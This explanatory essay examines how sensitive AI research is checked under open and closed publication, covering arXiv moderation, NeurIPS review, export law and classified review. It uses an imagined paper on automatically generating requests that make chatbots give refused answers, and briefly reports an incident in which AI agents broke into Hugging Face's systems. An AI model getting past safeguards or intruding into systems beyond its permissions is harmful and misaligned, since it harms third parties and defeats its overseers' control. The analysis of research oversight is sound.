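# Open and closed publication of sensitive AI research, and who checks it

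## How AI research reaches its readers, and what can be checked on the way

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers publish their work as papers, conference talks, company reports, code and trained systems. Open publication lets anyone read the work, while closed publication limits it to a chosen audience, such as the staff of one company or people with a security clearance. Most AI research carries no unusual risk however it is published, but some could help a reader do serious harm. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about who should examine that research before publication and what they should look for.

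Nearly all of the disputed work is dual-use research, meaning research with legitimate aims whose results could also serve to cause harm. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the term to AI as a whole, since the same systems, and the same knowledge of how to design them, can go to civilian or military use and to good or bad ends. A label that broad does little sorting. In practice people tend to call four groups of AI work sensitive:

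- methods that raise capability, for instance a training technique that makes a model much better at finding flaws in software;
- attacks on deployed systems, such as altered inputs that cause an image classifier to misread what is in front of it;
- tools for biology or chemistry, where a program that designs useful molecules might also design toxic ones;
- safety findings that expose weaknesses, including reports on how to get past a model's safeguards.

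The example from here on is an imagined paper in which a small team finds a way to automatically write requests that get commercial chatbots to give answers their developers trained them to refuse. The team tested the method on five chatbots, wrote a program that produces the requests, and trained a model to produce them faster. Developers could use the result to find and fix the weakness, but fraudsters could use it before they do.

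### Three checks

A correctness check examines whether a paper's claims are true and its methods sound. For the imagined paper, that means checking whether the attack succeeds as often as the team reports, whether the team counted successes fairly, and whether someone else can get the same numbers. A hazard check examines whether publishing a result could help someone cause serious harm. Here that depends on what the extracted answers contain, how many people use the five chatbots, and whether the developers can repair them before publication. A disclosure check examines whether the author has permission to reveal information that may be a state or trade secret. For example, a team member may have signed a confidentiality agreement with one of the five developers.

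These checks need different readers. A machine learning specialist may be good at the correctness check and have no idea what a criminal would find useful, and a lawyer can settle the disclosure check without following the experiment. Passing one check is little evidence that a paper will pass the others, and a paper can easily be both correct and dangerous. If the imagined attack works on all five chatbots and a stranger can repeat it from the text, the paper is good science, and for the same reasons it is a more dangerous tool.

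A wrong claim can also be harmless. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote on X that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that the mathematician who runs the website listing those problems replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake, which caused only embarrassment.

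Work can be cleared for release without being tested, at least by anyone outside. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them the work of an unreleased model. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) matched them to 372 open problems. OpenAI withheld the model's name and the prompts, so it had evidently decided what it was willing to reveal. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, a computer can verify only about 300 of the results in the form they were released. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, noted three early withdrawals, all from the manuscripts without such proofs. Tom's Hardware took the quick retractions and corrections as a sign that OpenAI had not checked the results in detail beforehand. That is an inference from outside, but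 three withdrawals out of 722 are also weak evidence of how many errors remain, since few people had yet had time to read the rest.

Even a strict correctness check applies only to the version that was checked. In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper with a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. The Hindustan Times (2026), in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The Lean proof may well be correct, but readers cannot rely on it to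 verify the proof in the paper.

### Four routes to a reader

The imagined team can publish fastest by posting a preprint, a paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review. AI researchers mostly use arXiv, a free online server. After the team uploads its file, the submission goes through automated checks and moderation, in which volunteers with expertise in the field briefly screen it for topic, form and basic scholarly standard. According to the server's page on its *Volunteer Moderators*, a moderator who finds no problem takes no action, and the paper goes up. The server can also move a submission to another subject category or decline it. None of these checks requires anyone to try the attack on a chatbot, and once the paper is up, the five developers and anyone who wants to harm them can read it at the same time.

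**A peer-reviewed conference.** In peer review, independent specialists assess a paper for a journal or conference. Conferences matter most in machine learning, and NeurIPS is among the largest. Its reviewers, who are other researchers in the field, would score the imagined paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality without learning the authors' names. The authors would answer the reviewers' criticisms in writing. An area chair would weigh the reviews and answers, then decide with a senior area chair whether to accept the paper. Program chairs oversee the whole process. Area chairs have the most influence, and NeurIPS told them in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that their judgment "largely determines our program".

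Peer review does check correctness, but its depth varies. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material, where authors put code and data. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not screen it for security, and it advises reviewers to run it only in an isolated environment. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A 3 means "fairly confident", and its description includes not having carefully checked the mathematics or other details. A reviewer could therefore recommend the imagined paper, in good faith and within the rules, without having run the attack.

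NeurIPS also checks papers for hazards. A reviewer or area chair can flag a paper for possible breaches of the conference's code of ethics, which lists "safety and security" among its concerns, and the paper then goes to ethics reviewers. In its *Call for Ethics Reviewers* for 2026, NeurIPS asked volunteers to take up to five papers each during July and August. Ethics reviewers comment on risks and recommend ways to reduce them, but they cannot reject a paper. The program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds in extreme cases, whatever its scientific merit. Under the handbook, reviewers and chairs can also act on a clear problem without waiting for an ethics review. One of the handbook's examples is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method, which they may reject or send back for revision.

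Rejection by NeurIPS, however, prevents a paper's publication only at NeurIPS. The conference allows authors to post preprints during review, so the imagined paper could have been on arXiv for weeks before an ethics reviewer opened it. Authors may also choose to make rejected papers public on the reviewing site.

**A company's own report or blog.** If the team worked for an AI company, colleagues and managers would read the paper before release, and the company could stop it for any reason. It could also publish the paper without showing it to any outside reader first. Some companies say they check their research for hazards. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes a 2019 statement by Google that it reviews research for potential abuse before sharing it. The factors Google named were the scale of benefit against harm, the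 nature and uniqueness of the work, and the options for reducing the risk. Outsiders must rely on the company's own account of how such a review works in a given case.

Commercial interest is another reason to review a paper before publication. The Information reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* that Meta had begun to require additional review of papers from its research laboratory FAIR. Some members saw this as restricting a freedom they had previously had. At the time, Meta was pushing the laboratory to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. This suggests that the reviewers were checking what the papers would disclose, although the people who spoke to The Information may not have known everything the reviewers were asked to look for.

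A company can also have a result checked for correctness before releasing it. In October 2026 OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it would like to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, the Hindustan Times reported. Until the proof is released, nobody outside the committee can check the claim.

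Companies also have some say over papers by outsiders who depend on them for access. AI developers let independent evaluators test their models, and Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that it had seen a contract barring such an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from a report by two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, on an incident in which agents running on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood said that the other edits they made after OpenAI's feedback removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that fear of discouraging developers from such investigations had influenced some of their choices in drafting and redacting.

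OpenAI told Reuters that it seeks no approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. Where they overlap, a disclosure check removes material that a hazard check would need.

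**A classified report.** A government restricts classified research by law to people with clearance and a need to know. If the imagined team had worked for an intelligence agency, its readers would be cleared colleagues and officials, and the agency could keep the report from everyone else indefinitely. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*, points out that scientists doing classified work cannot take full advantage of ordinary peer review. Some peer review does happen in secret, though. In 2013 the US intelligence community set up a secret journal, the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, which a budget document described as the first peer-reviewed journal of its kind.

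The National Security Agency released the same journal's tables of contents after a Freedom of Information Act request, but blacked out many of the titles. One of the withheld titles had already appeared in a public report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A disclosure check like this one determines whether an official may release information, and the official may still be barred from releasing it after it becomes public.

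### Paper, code and weights

Researchers can publish a paper, code or model weights, and each lets readers do different things. A paper explains an idea and reports results, and a skilled reader can often rebuild the method from it, given enough time and computing power. Code is the program itself, so a reader can repeat the experiment without guessing at details the paper leaves out. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and its makers cannot recall them once others have copies. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the trained model without paying to train it, and can train it further for purposes its makers never intended.

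The imagined team would decide separately whether to publish its paper, its code and the weights of its own model. The paper could describe the attack in general terms without including any working requests. The code would let a competent programmer produce such requests, and the weights would let someone with much less skill produce thousands of them.

Researchers already limit what they release, often for practical or commercial reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya distinguish what is released from when and to whom, and they observe that few laboratories always release systems that readers can run. Many papers omit the models, data and source code needed for a straightforward replication. When OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model in February 2019, it described the work but initially withheld the full model, citing concerns about malicious use. NeurIPS asks authors for enough information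 to reproduce their results, which can be a description of the code instead of the code. It also asks them to include safeguards when they release models with a high risk of misuse, such as a code of conduct that users must accept.

A reader without the imagined team's code and weights will find it harder to misuse the attack, but also harder to discover that the reported success rate is wrong. Withholding such material can therefore weaken the check on correctness, unless someone trustworthy sees it in private.

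An open paper may be published before anyone has tested its claims, and a secret report may have to pass a reviewer who looks only for secrets. The question for sensitive AI research is therefore which of the three checks open and secret work each get, and who performs them.

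## Whether secret research is checked more closely than open research

Anyone may examine open research, so people often assume that it gets more checking than secret research. The argument that secret work gets more scrutiny has three premises:

- Secret work has assigned readers. It cannot leave its institution until a particular person has passed it.
- Assigned readers read closely because they answer for the result, whereas most potential readers skim a paper or never open it.
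- US export controls largely exempt research that its authors intend to publish, and accepting limits on publication can forfeit the exemption. Universities therefore have a reason to avoid review.

Classified work has assigned readers who check whether it can be disclosed, since an author cannot decide alone to release a document. Whether anyone also checks the results depends on the institution. Open work has assigned readers too, once its authors submit it to a conference or journal. The difference is greatest for preprints, since arXiv's moderators have a very large number of submissions to screen.

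The claim about close reading is harder to test. People who must sign a form have a reason to read what they sign, but they can also be rushed or junior to the author. In open review, NeurIPS reviewers do not have to check the mathematics carefully. When a cleared reader misses an error in a secret report, outsiders seldom hear of it, so nobody can use public records to compare the error rates of secret and open review.

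### What the export rules reward

The exemption for university research grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when US officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology through open science. Physics Today reported in 1987 that the government had used export regulations and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreign nationals attended. Several professional societies protested, and a few began to censor themselves. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that only a small part of the technology reaching the Soviet Union came from universities and open scientific communication.

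President Reagan settled the matter on paper in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. These results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and where national security requires control, the government is to use classification. An agency must decide whether to classify a project before it awards the grant, and must review its grants periodically afterwards.

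The directive leaves almost no category between classified and unrestricted research. Officials may not restrict an unclassified paper, even a dangerous one, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". That exception is wide, since export control rests on a statute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. Restrictions on unclassified work returned after the attacks of September 2001. In June 2008 the Defense Department told its agencies to stop imposing them on fundamental research, according to *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

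NSDD-189 limits what the government may impose. It does not prevent a university from asking someone to review a paper, so any reason to avoid review has to come from the export regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS's current rule, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, places technology from fundamental research outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. They count as intending to publish only to the extent that they are free to do so without restriction. If they accept restrictions, they lose the exemption until those restrictions expire or are removed.

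According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research meant for publication qualifies for the exemption whether or not a journal ever accepts it. Northern Michigan University tells its researchers in *Export Administration Regulations* that most of their work should be exempt as long as the university has not accepted restrictions on publishing the results.

A project that loses the exemption is still legal, but its unpublished technology becomes subject to the export rules, and the researchers may need a licence to share it with a foreign national, even a student in the same laboratory. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, a legal analysis from 2026, explains that the need for a licence depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use. Published information is outside the regulations, apart from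 some encryption code, so the burden falls in the months before publication, when a pre-publication review would take place. That could be a serious deterrent for a machine learning group with many foreign students.

The rule still permits several kinds of review. A university can temporarily delay a paper to protect a patent. A sponsor can check that the paper does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres can use their employer's own review system. Researchers can also voluntarily submit work to the US government, and it still counts as intended for publication if they release it in line with the review. If a government funder can withhold permission to publish, the exemption is lost only until the researchers have satisfied the funder's controls and are free to publish.

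Older guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes an official answer to a researcher whose Department of Energy grant required clearance before publication. That requirement did not bring the paper under the export rules, but publishing in breach of the grant could still lead to penalties under other laws.

The premise about export law is therefore only partly right, because a university has a legal reason to refuse an outside veto but not outside advice. If the team with the chatbot attack asks three outside specialists for advice and keeps the decision to itself, nothing in the rule's wording treats that as a restriction on publication. If the team instead signs a contract that lets a private panel block the paper because it is dangerous, it accepts a restriction that is not among the permitted reviews, and a university lawyer could reasonably object. The permitted private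 reviews protect patents and trade secrets, so a company can protect its own information more easily than a scientific panel can stop publication of a weapon design.

The US government has recently tightened the rules around open research without changing NSDD-189, which Mondaq's analysis describes as still current but under pressure. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation announced that its grantees may not use its money for research with organisations on certain restricted lists. The policy was expected to take effect in the fiscal year that began in October, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). In its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), the White House calls for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects where appropriate. It also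 promises to reduce over-classification that keeps experts from taking part. These measures concern who does the research, with whom, and who can see it, but none of them assigns anyone to check whether a finished paper is correct.

### How reviewers handle classified work

US officials with the authority to classify information decide which kinds of information would damage national security if they became public. They record these decisions in classification guides, which list the level of secrecy for each topic and how long it lasts. A guide might make a device's range secret but not its existence. Writing the guide involves something close to a hazard check, because the official must judge what harm disclosure could do. But the official makes that judgment once for a whole topic, often years before anyone writes a particular report on it.

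People trained as classifiers then apply the guide to individual documents. At the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, this training is mandatory, and classifiers may rule only on subjects for which they hold authority. They compare each passage with the guide and mark what has to stay secret. Because they check only for disclosure, they can correctly pass a report with bad physics in it.

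The same check applies after people leave government. Those given access to the most sensitive intelligence sign an agreement to submit relevant writing for review for the rest of their lives. The Supreme Court upheld such an agreement in 1980 in a case against Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. Snepp lost his earnings from the book, even though the government did not claim in court that it contained classified information. The reviewers' task is to find secrets, so they probably won't correct factual mistakes in a former officer's memoir.

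The nuclear weapons laboratories do check each other's work for correctness. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore both design nuclear weapons, and they compete for work and prestige. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so the laboratories cannot settle a disagreement about a weapon by detonating one. Physicists at each laboratory assess the other's designs with their own computer models. They have the expertise, the data and a motive to find fault, which makes this the best example of close scrutiny in secret research. The arrangement is unusual, because few secret projects have a rival of equal skill with access to the same secrets.

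The classified *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering* (JSCoRE) also checks papers for correctness, through peer review by people with clearances. But in a budget document quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the intelligence community explained that researchers doing non-public cybersecurity work had lacked a widely recognised, high-quality secure venue for their results. If so, until 2013 much secret work in that field went without the routine peer review available to an ordinary academic paper, which counts against the argument that secret research is checked more closely. The Pentagon's research agency had once published a secret journal, the *Journal of Defense Research*, and the science journalist David Malakoff wrote in 2013 that military and intelligence services around the world had long run such journals.

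### A calculation with assumed numbers

A small calculation shows how much depends on the number of people who read closely. The numbers are assumptions for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a secret report contains one serious error, and five assigned readers each have an independent 30% chance of finding it. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 83%.

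An open paper contains the same error. Papers of its kind get an average of 0.5 close readers, and the number for any one paper follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent chance events, so about 61% get none. If each close reader again has a 30% chance of finding the error, the average number who find it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^−0.15, or 14%. The paper would need an average of about six close readers to do as well as the secret report. An average of five is not quite enough, because some papers with that average will attract only one or two.

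The assumption that readers err independently favours the secret report. Colleagues at one laboratory often have the same training and rely on the same software, so when one of them misses an error, the others may miss it too. Suppose half of all errors are invisible to everyone on the team, and each reader has a 60% chance of finding any other error. A single reader still finds 30% of errors on average, but the five together now find only 49%, and adding more colleagues of the same kind could never raise the figure above 50%.

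If open readers come from varied backgrounds and have different blind spots, the paper needs an average of only about 2.3 of them to match the team. If the team's five members always succeed or fail together, they are equivalent to one reader.

| Assumption about the five assigned readers | They find the error | An open paper with 0.5 varied close readers finds it | Average open readers needed to match |
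|---|---:|---:|---:|
| They err independently | 83% | 14% | 5.9 |
| Half of all errors are invisible to the whole team | 49% | 14% | 2.3 |
| They all find it or all miss it | 30% | 14% | 1.2 |

Even in the last row, an open paper that averages half a reader does worse than a paper with assigned readers. Assigned readers are less of an advantage when they share blind spots, but they are still better than no readers.

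An average of 0.5 close readers per paper can also come from a very uneven distribution. If one paper in a hundred gets 50 close readers and the rest get none, readers will almost certainly find an error in that paper but will never find one in the other 99. A paper that attracts 0.5 close readers a year will take about twelve years to reach six. That may be soon enough to correct a theorem, but a dangerous method would have been public for all that time.

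The 83% figure also holds only if the five readers are looking for errors. Five classifiers comparing the report with a classification guide could do that job perfectly and still miss the error.

### The case that secrecy protects mistakes

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had chaired a large research laboratory, argued that secrecy damages the process by which people correct errors. He took the title from a remark by the physicist Niels Bohr. Kantrowitz conceded that openness also informs an adversary, but claimed that in a long peacetime rivalry an open society gains more from it than its adversaries do.

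Kantrowitz started from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error. Trial requires people to hear unexpected ideas, which hierarchies rarely welcome. An inventor usually has to win support outside the hierarchy first, which is difficult when the project is secret. How easily an error can be eliminated depends on whose it is. He called an error "ordinary" if people can correct it without embarrassing anyone powerful, and "cherished" if powerful people have prestige, money or political standing invested in it. In open science, people fight over cherished errors in meetings and journals. In a secret project, he argued, the fight becomes political, and the side with more influence wins.

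Kantrowitz expected secrecy to do more damage when the technical step was larger. A small improvement needs mostly planning, but a large advance needs research and invention, so the project has to find and discard many mistakes. He also expected the damage to grow with time, because secrecy lets officials hide waste and win disputes with other agencies, and colleagues who watch them succeed learn to do the same. A new organisation can escape this for a while. He credited the secret successes of the Second World War to scientists who brought their habits from open research, and thought a long-established secrecy system would have done much worse.

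Kantrowitz accepted that some things, such as the positions of submarines, should stay secret. For the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned US shield against ballistic missiles, he would also have kept secret the designs of decoys that could fool it. But he wanted the government to fund cheap, unclassified academic research on the underlying science, separate from the secret programmes. His model was cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected that a few mathematicians working openly might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that this objection assumed those countries' secret experts would miss what the open mathematicians found. If so, secret experts in the United States might miss such things too.

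Kantrowitz's essay gives few examples and no measurements, and he admitted that researchers, including himself, start with a strong bias towards openness. Private companies, including AI developers, do much of their development in secret and often succeed, although they may suffer for their mistakes sooner than a government would because they face more competition. Some secret agencies have also worked for decades without an obvious decline. His distinction between ordinary and cherished errors is useful even if secrecy does not corrupt every institution, because assigned readers who work for the person with the cherished error may find it and say nothing.

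In 1997 the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, created by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reached a similar conclusion about government as a whole. It described secrecy as a form of regulation whose full extent citizens cannot see. It accepted that some secrets are necessary, but argued that too much secrecy leaves policymakers badly informed, prevents the public from holding them to account, and weakens protection for the secrets that matter. Moynihan's main historical example was a set of Soviet intelligence messages that US Army codebreakers had read. He argued that the Army never told President Truman about them, so Truman lacked evidence about Soviet spying. Historians still disagree about how much Truman knew.

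Secrecy also makes it harder to argue with an expert. *Security Classification of Information* describes how an official can claim inside knowledge and say that anyone who had it would agree. Citizens, and often members of Congress, must then accept the decision without seeing the evidence.

Some experimental evidence suggests that secrecy makes people less critical. *The Secrecy Heuristic*, published in 2014 by Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, reports three experiments. In the first, participants gave more weight to secret information than to public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, participants rated government documents as higher in quality when they were presented as secret. The third found the same effect, and participants also thought better of other people's decisions when these relied on secret information.

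These participants were judging foreign policy and were not specialists looking for mistakes in a technical report. An experienced reader with a clearance may no longer be impressed by a secret stamp. If the effect does carry over, it undermines the assumption that assigned readers are as critical as open ones. In the calculation above, lowering each assigned reader's chance of success from 30% to 20% would cut the team's chance from 83% to 67%.

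### What happened in four cases

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM designed in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The design was public, but the reasons behind parts of it were not, and outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method that recovers a key by tracing how small differences between inputs change the outputs. DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known of the method by 1974 and had strengthened the cipher against it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept the method secret because it could break many other ciphers.

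DES is good evidence that a closed group can check a design better than the open community of its day, since the secret analysts were about sixteen years ahead. Expertise probably explains more of this lead than secrecy does, because IBM and the NSA had assembled specialists when few academics worked on ciphers. Secrecy preserved the lead and may have denied attackers a tool, but it also left other designers to build ciphers that differential cryptanalysis could break.

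Critics working in the open found the flaw that mattered most in practice, which was that the key was too short. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned of this in 1977 and estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. The NSA had favoured the short key, and outside critics could not make the government change it.

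Open researchers had years to study SIKE before two of them broke it. SIKE was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to find encryption that quantum computers could not break. It let two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel, using a method called SIDH. Each party chose a secret isogeny, a kind of map from one elliptic curve to another, and published the curve it led to. Finding the map from the two curves alone seemed very hard. According to *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum-Safe Security* (2025), SIKE's very small public keys, under 600 bytes, helped make it a leading contender.

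The weakness was some extra data that the two parties needed to arrive at the same key. Each had to publish where its secret map sent certain points on the starting curve. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those points to recover the key. As *POKEx* (2026) explains, their attack divides the secret map into a chain of small steps and guesses them one at a time. A theorem by Ernst Kani lets the attacker test each guess. This replaces an impossibly large search with a series of small ones, and an ordinary computer could recover a key in about an hour. Other researchers soon generalised the attack, and SIKE's designers withdrew the scheme, as *MCSI* (2026) recounts. The attack does not affect CSIDH, a related method that does not publish the extra points.

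Two years earlier, de Quehen, Kutas and colleagues (2020), in *Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants*, had used the same kind of published points to break several relatives of SIDH. They also built deliberately weak versions to show how the attack worked, and stressed that their results revealed no weakness in SIKE. This looks like the shared blind spot in the calculation, since good readers had looked in the right place but lacked a theorem that few cryptographers knew.

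Because SIKE was public, people whom nobody had assigned to check it could break it before NIST made it a standard, although they did not find the flaw quickly. A secret panel would have found it only if one of its members had known the theorem and thought to use it. An intelligence agency may have found the flaw this way and kept it secret, in which case its check protected nobody else.

**Castle Bravo.** On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. Most of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-7, which they had expected to contribute very little. When fast neutrons hit the lithium-7, it produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that added fuel to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died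 later that year.

The correctness check failed here among some of the best-qualified cleared physicists in the world. The case is weaker evidence that secrecy caused the failure. Outside physicists could not question the prediction because they did not know the composition of the fuel, but nothing shows that they would have caught the mistake. The mistake also looks ordinary in Kantrowitz's sense, since nobody powerful had a stake in lithium-7 being inert and the explosion revealed the error at once.

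Secrecy had a clearer effect on what happened afterwards. *Security Classification of Information* describes some of the secrecy about fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s as unnecessary, and uses it as an example of how governments lose credibility. Some of the missing facts came from outsiders such as the British physicist Joseph Rotblat, who used Japanese measurements of the ash from the fishing boat to work out that much of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium. US officials had not announced this.

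In 2014 engineers found Heartbleed, a serious bug in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message and get it back. The request included the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. If the stated length was much greater than the real one, OpenSSL returned the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Anyone could have read the faulty code during the two years it was in use.

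Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, explain why that was not enough. They defend the view, common among security specialists, that hiding a system's design is a poor main defence because attackers may find the flaw anyway. But they also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly, and another author's point that those who benefit from open software have too little incentive to develop it further. This was true of OpenSSL, which had very little money and only a handful of regular developers, even though companies worth billions of dollars depended on it.

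One of those developers had reviewed the faulty code before accepting it and missed the bug. Under the calculation's assumptions, a single assigned reader misses an error 70% of the time. Openness later helped because Google could examine the code without permission, and one of its engineers found the bug at about the same time as a Finnish security company. Closing the code would have removed such readers without adding others. After the disclosure, the code stayed open, and a group of large technology companies began to pay for work on OpenSSL and similar projects, which gave more people the job of reading it.

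## Who checks an AI paper that is posted without peer review

The first person outside the imagined team to read its paper on the chatbot attack would be someone at arXiv, who would probably spend about a minute on it.

### From upload to posting

A researcher posting to a section of arXiv for the first time needs an endorsement from an established author in the same field. Until January 2026 an academic email address was enough. Jones (2026) reported in *Science* that arXiv tightened the rule because of a rise in fraudulent submissions, many written with AI. Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, told her that the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting.

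Endorsers do little checking. arXiv expects them to know the author or see the paper, and to refuse anyone unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field. It does not require them to read the paper in detail or verify that it is correct. A member of the imagined team who had posted in the same section before could upload the attack paper without an endorsement.

According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv next uses an algorithm to find papers with unchecked machine-written text, and a quality-assurance tool can hold a suspicious paper until someone looks at it. Staff check that the paper meets technical requirements.

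A volunteer moderator, who has the highest degree in the field, then screens the paper. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, a moderator typically spends about 10 minutes a day screening 10 papers. Moderators can decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, or that is a course project or research proposal. They can also decline one for plagiarism, falsified content or serious misrepresentation of data, but in a minute they will notice only crude cases.

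Presentation is much easier to judge at that speed, but it has become a poor guide to quality. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, has said that moderators can no longer rely on how well a paper engages with the relevant literature and methods. Singh (2025), who visited Ginsparg at Cornell University, also warned that language models can now make a paper look scholarly.

arXiv's moderation rules contain nothing specific about dangerous research. They do have a paragraph on images that may cause offence, and moderators may decline a paper because of one, but there is no equivalent for a paper with working instructions for an attack. arXiv reserves the right to decline or remove any content, so a moderator who noticed a dangerous paper could try to stop it. The rules just don't ask anyone to look for one, whereas bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, does some screening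 of this kind.

A posted paper is also hard to take back. Once a paper is announced, arXiv treats it as part of the permanent scholarly record and considers removal requests only if the submitter had no legal right to agree to the licence. arXiv can also withdraw papers that break its policies. If the imagined team learned a week later that fraudsters were using its attack, it would have no grounds to request removal, and many people would already have copies.

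### Twice as many papers in two years

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv handled about 30,000 tickets in all of 2023, so the monthly number has more than tripled since then, while submissions have grown about 2.3 times. If arXiv counted tickets the same way in both years, the average paper now causes more work than it did in 2023.

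AI papers account for a good part of the growth. Both Avasthi (2026) and the Russian outlet The Insider (2026) report that cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026) gave a sixfold increase for computer science as a whole, which can't be right because computer science already supplied more than a third of arXiv's papers in 2024, and six times that would exceed everything arXiv received in September 2026.

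arXiv had 205 moderators in 2023 and now says only that it relies on hundreds of volunteers. With 205 moderators, September's submissions come to about 197 each, up from about 85 a month in 2023. With 170 moderators the figure would be 237. At a minute per paper, 197 papers take a little over three hours a month, which sounds manageable. But moderators in the AI categories probably have far more than the average, and papers that raise questions take longer. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that the number of papers held for review had risen even faster than the rejection rate.

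arXiv has responded by restricting who can post and how much. In October 2025 it began to require proof that a journal or conference had accepted a computer science survey or position paper before it would post one. The Decoder reported that arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, though moderators had let them in at their discretion, and that many of the recent surveys were little more than annotated bibliographies. The endorsement rule followed in January.

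In May 2026, arXiv announced that it would ban authors for a year if they submitted obviously AI-generated work, 404 Media reported. Authors may still use AI, but they are responsible for its output. Sigurðsson said that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover chatbot instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator flags the paper, the section chair must independently confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal.

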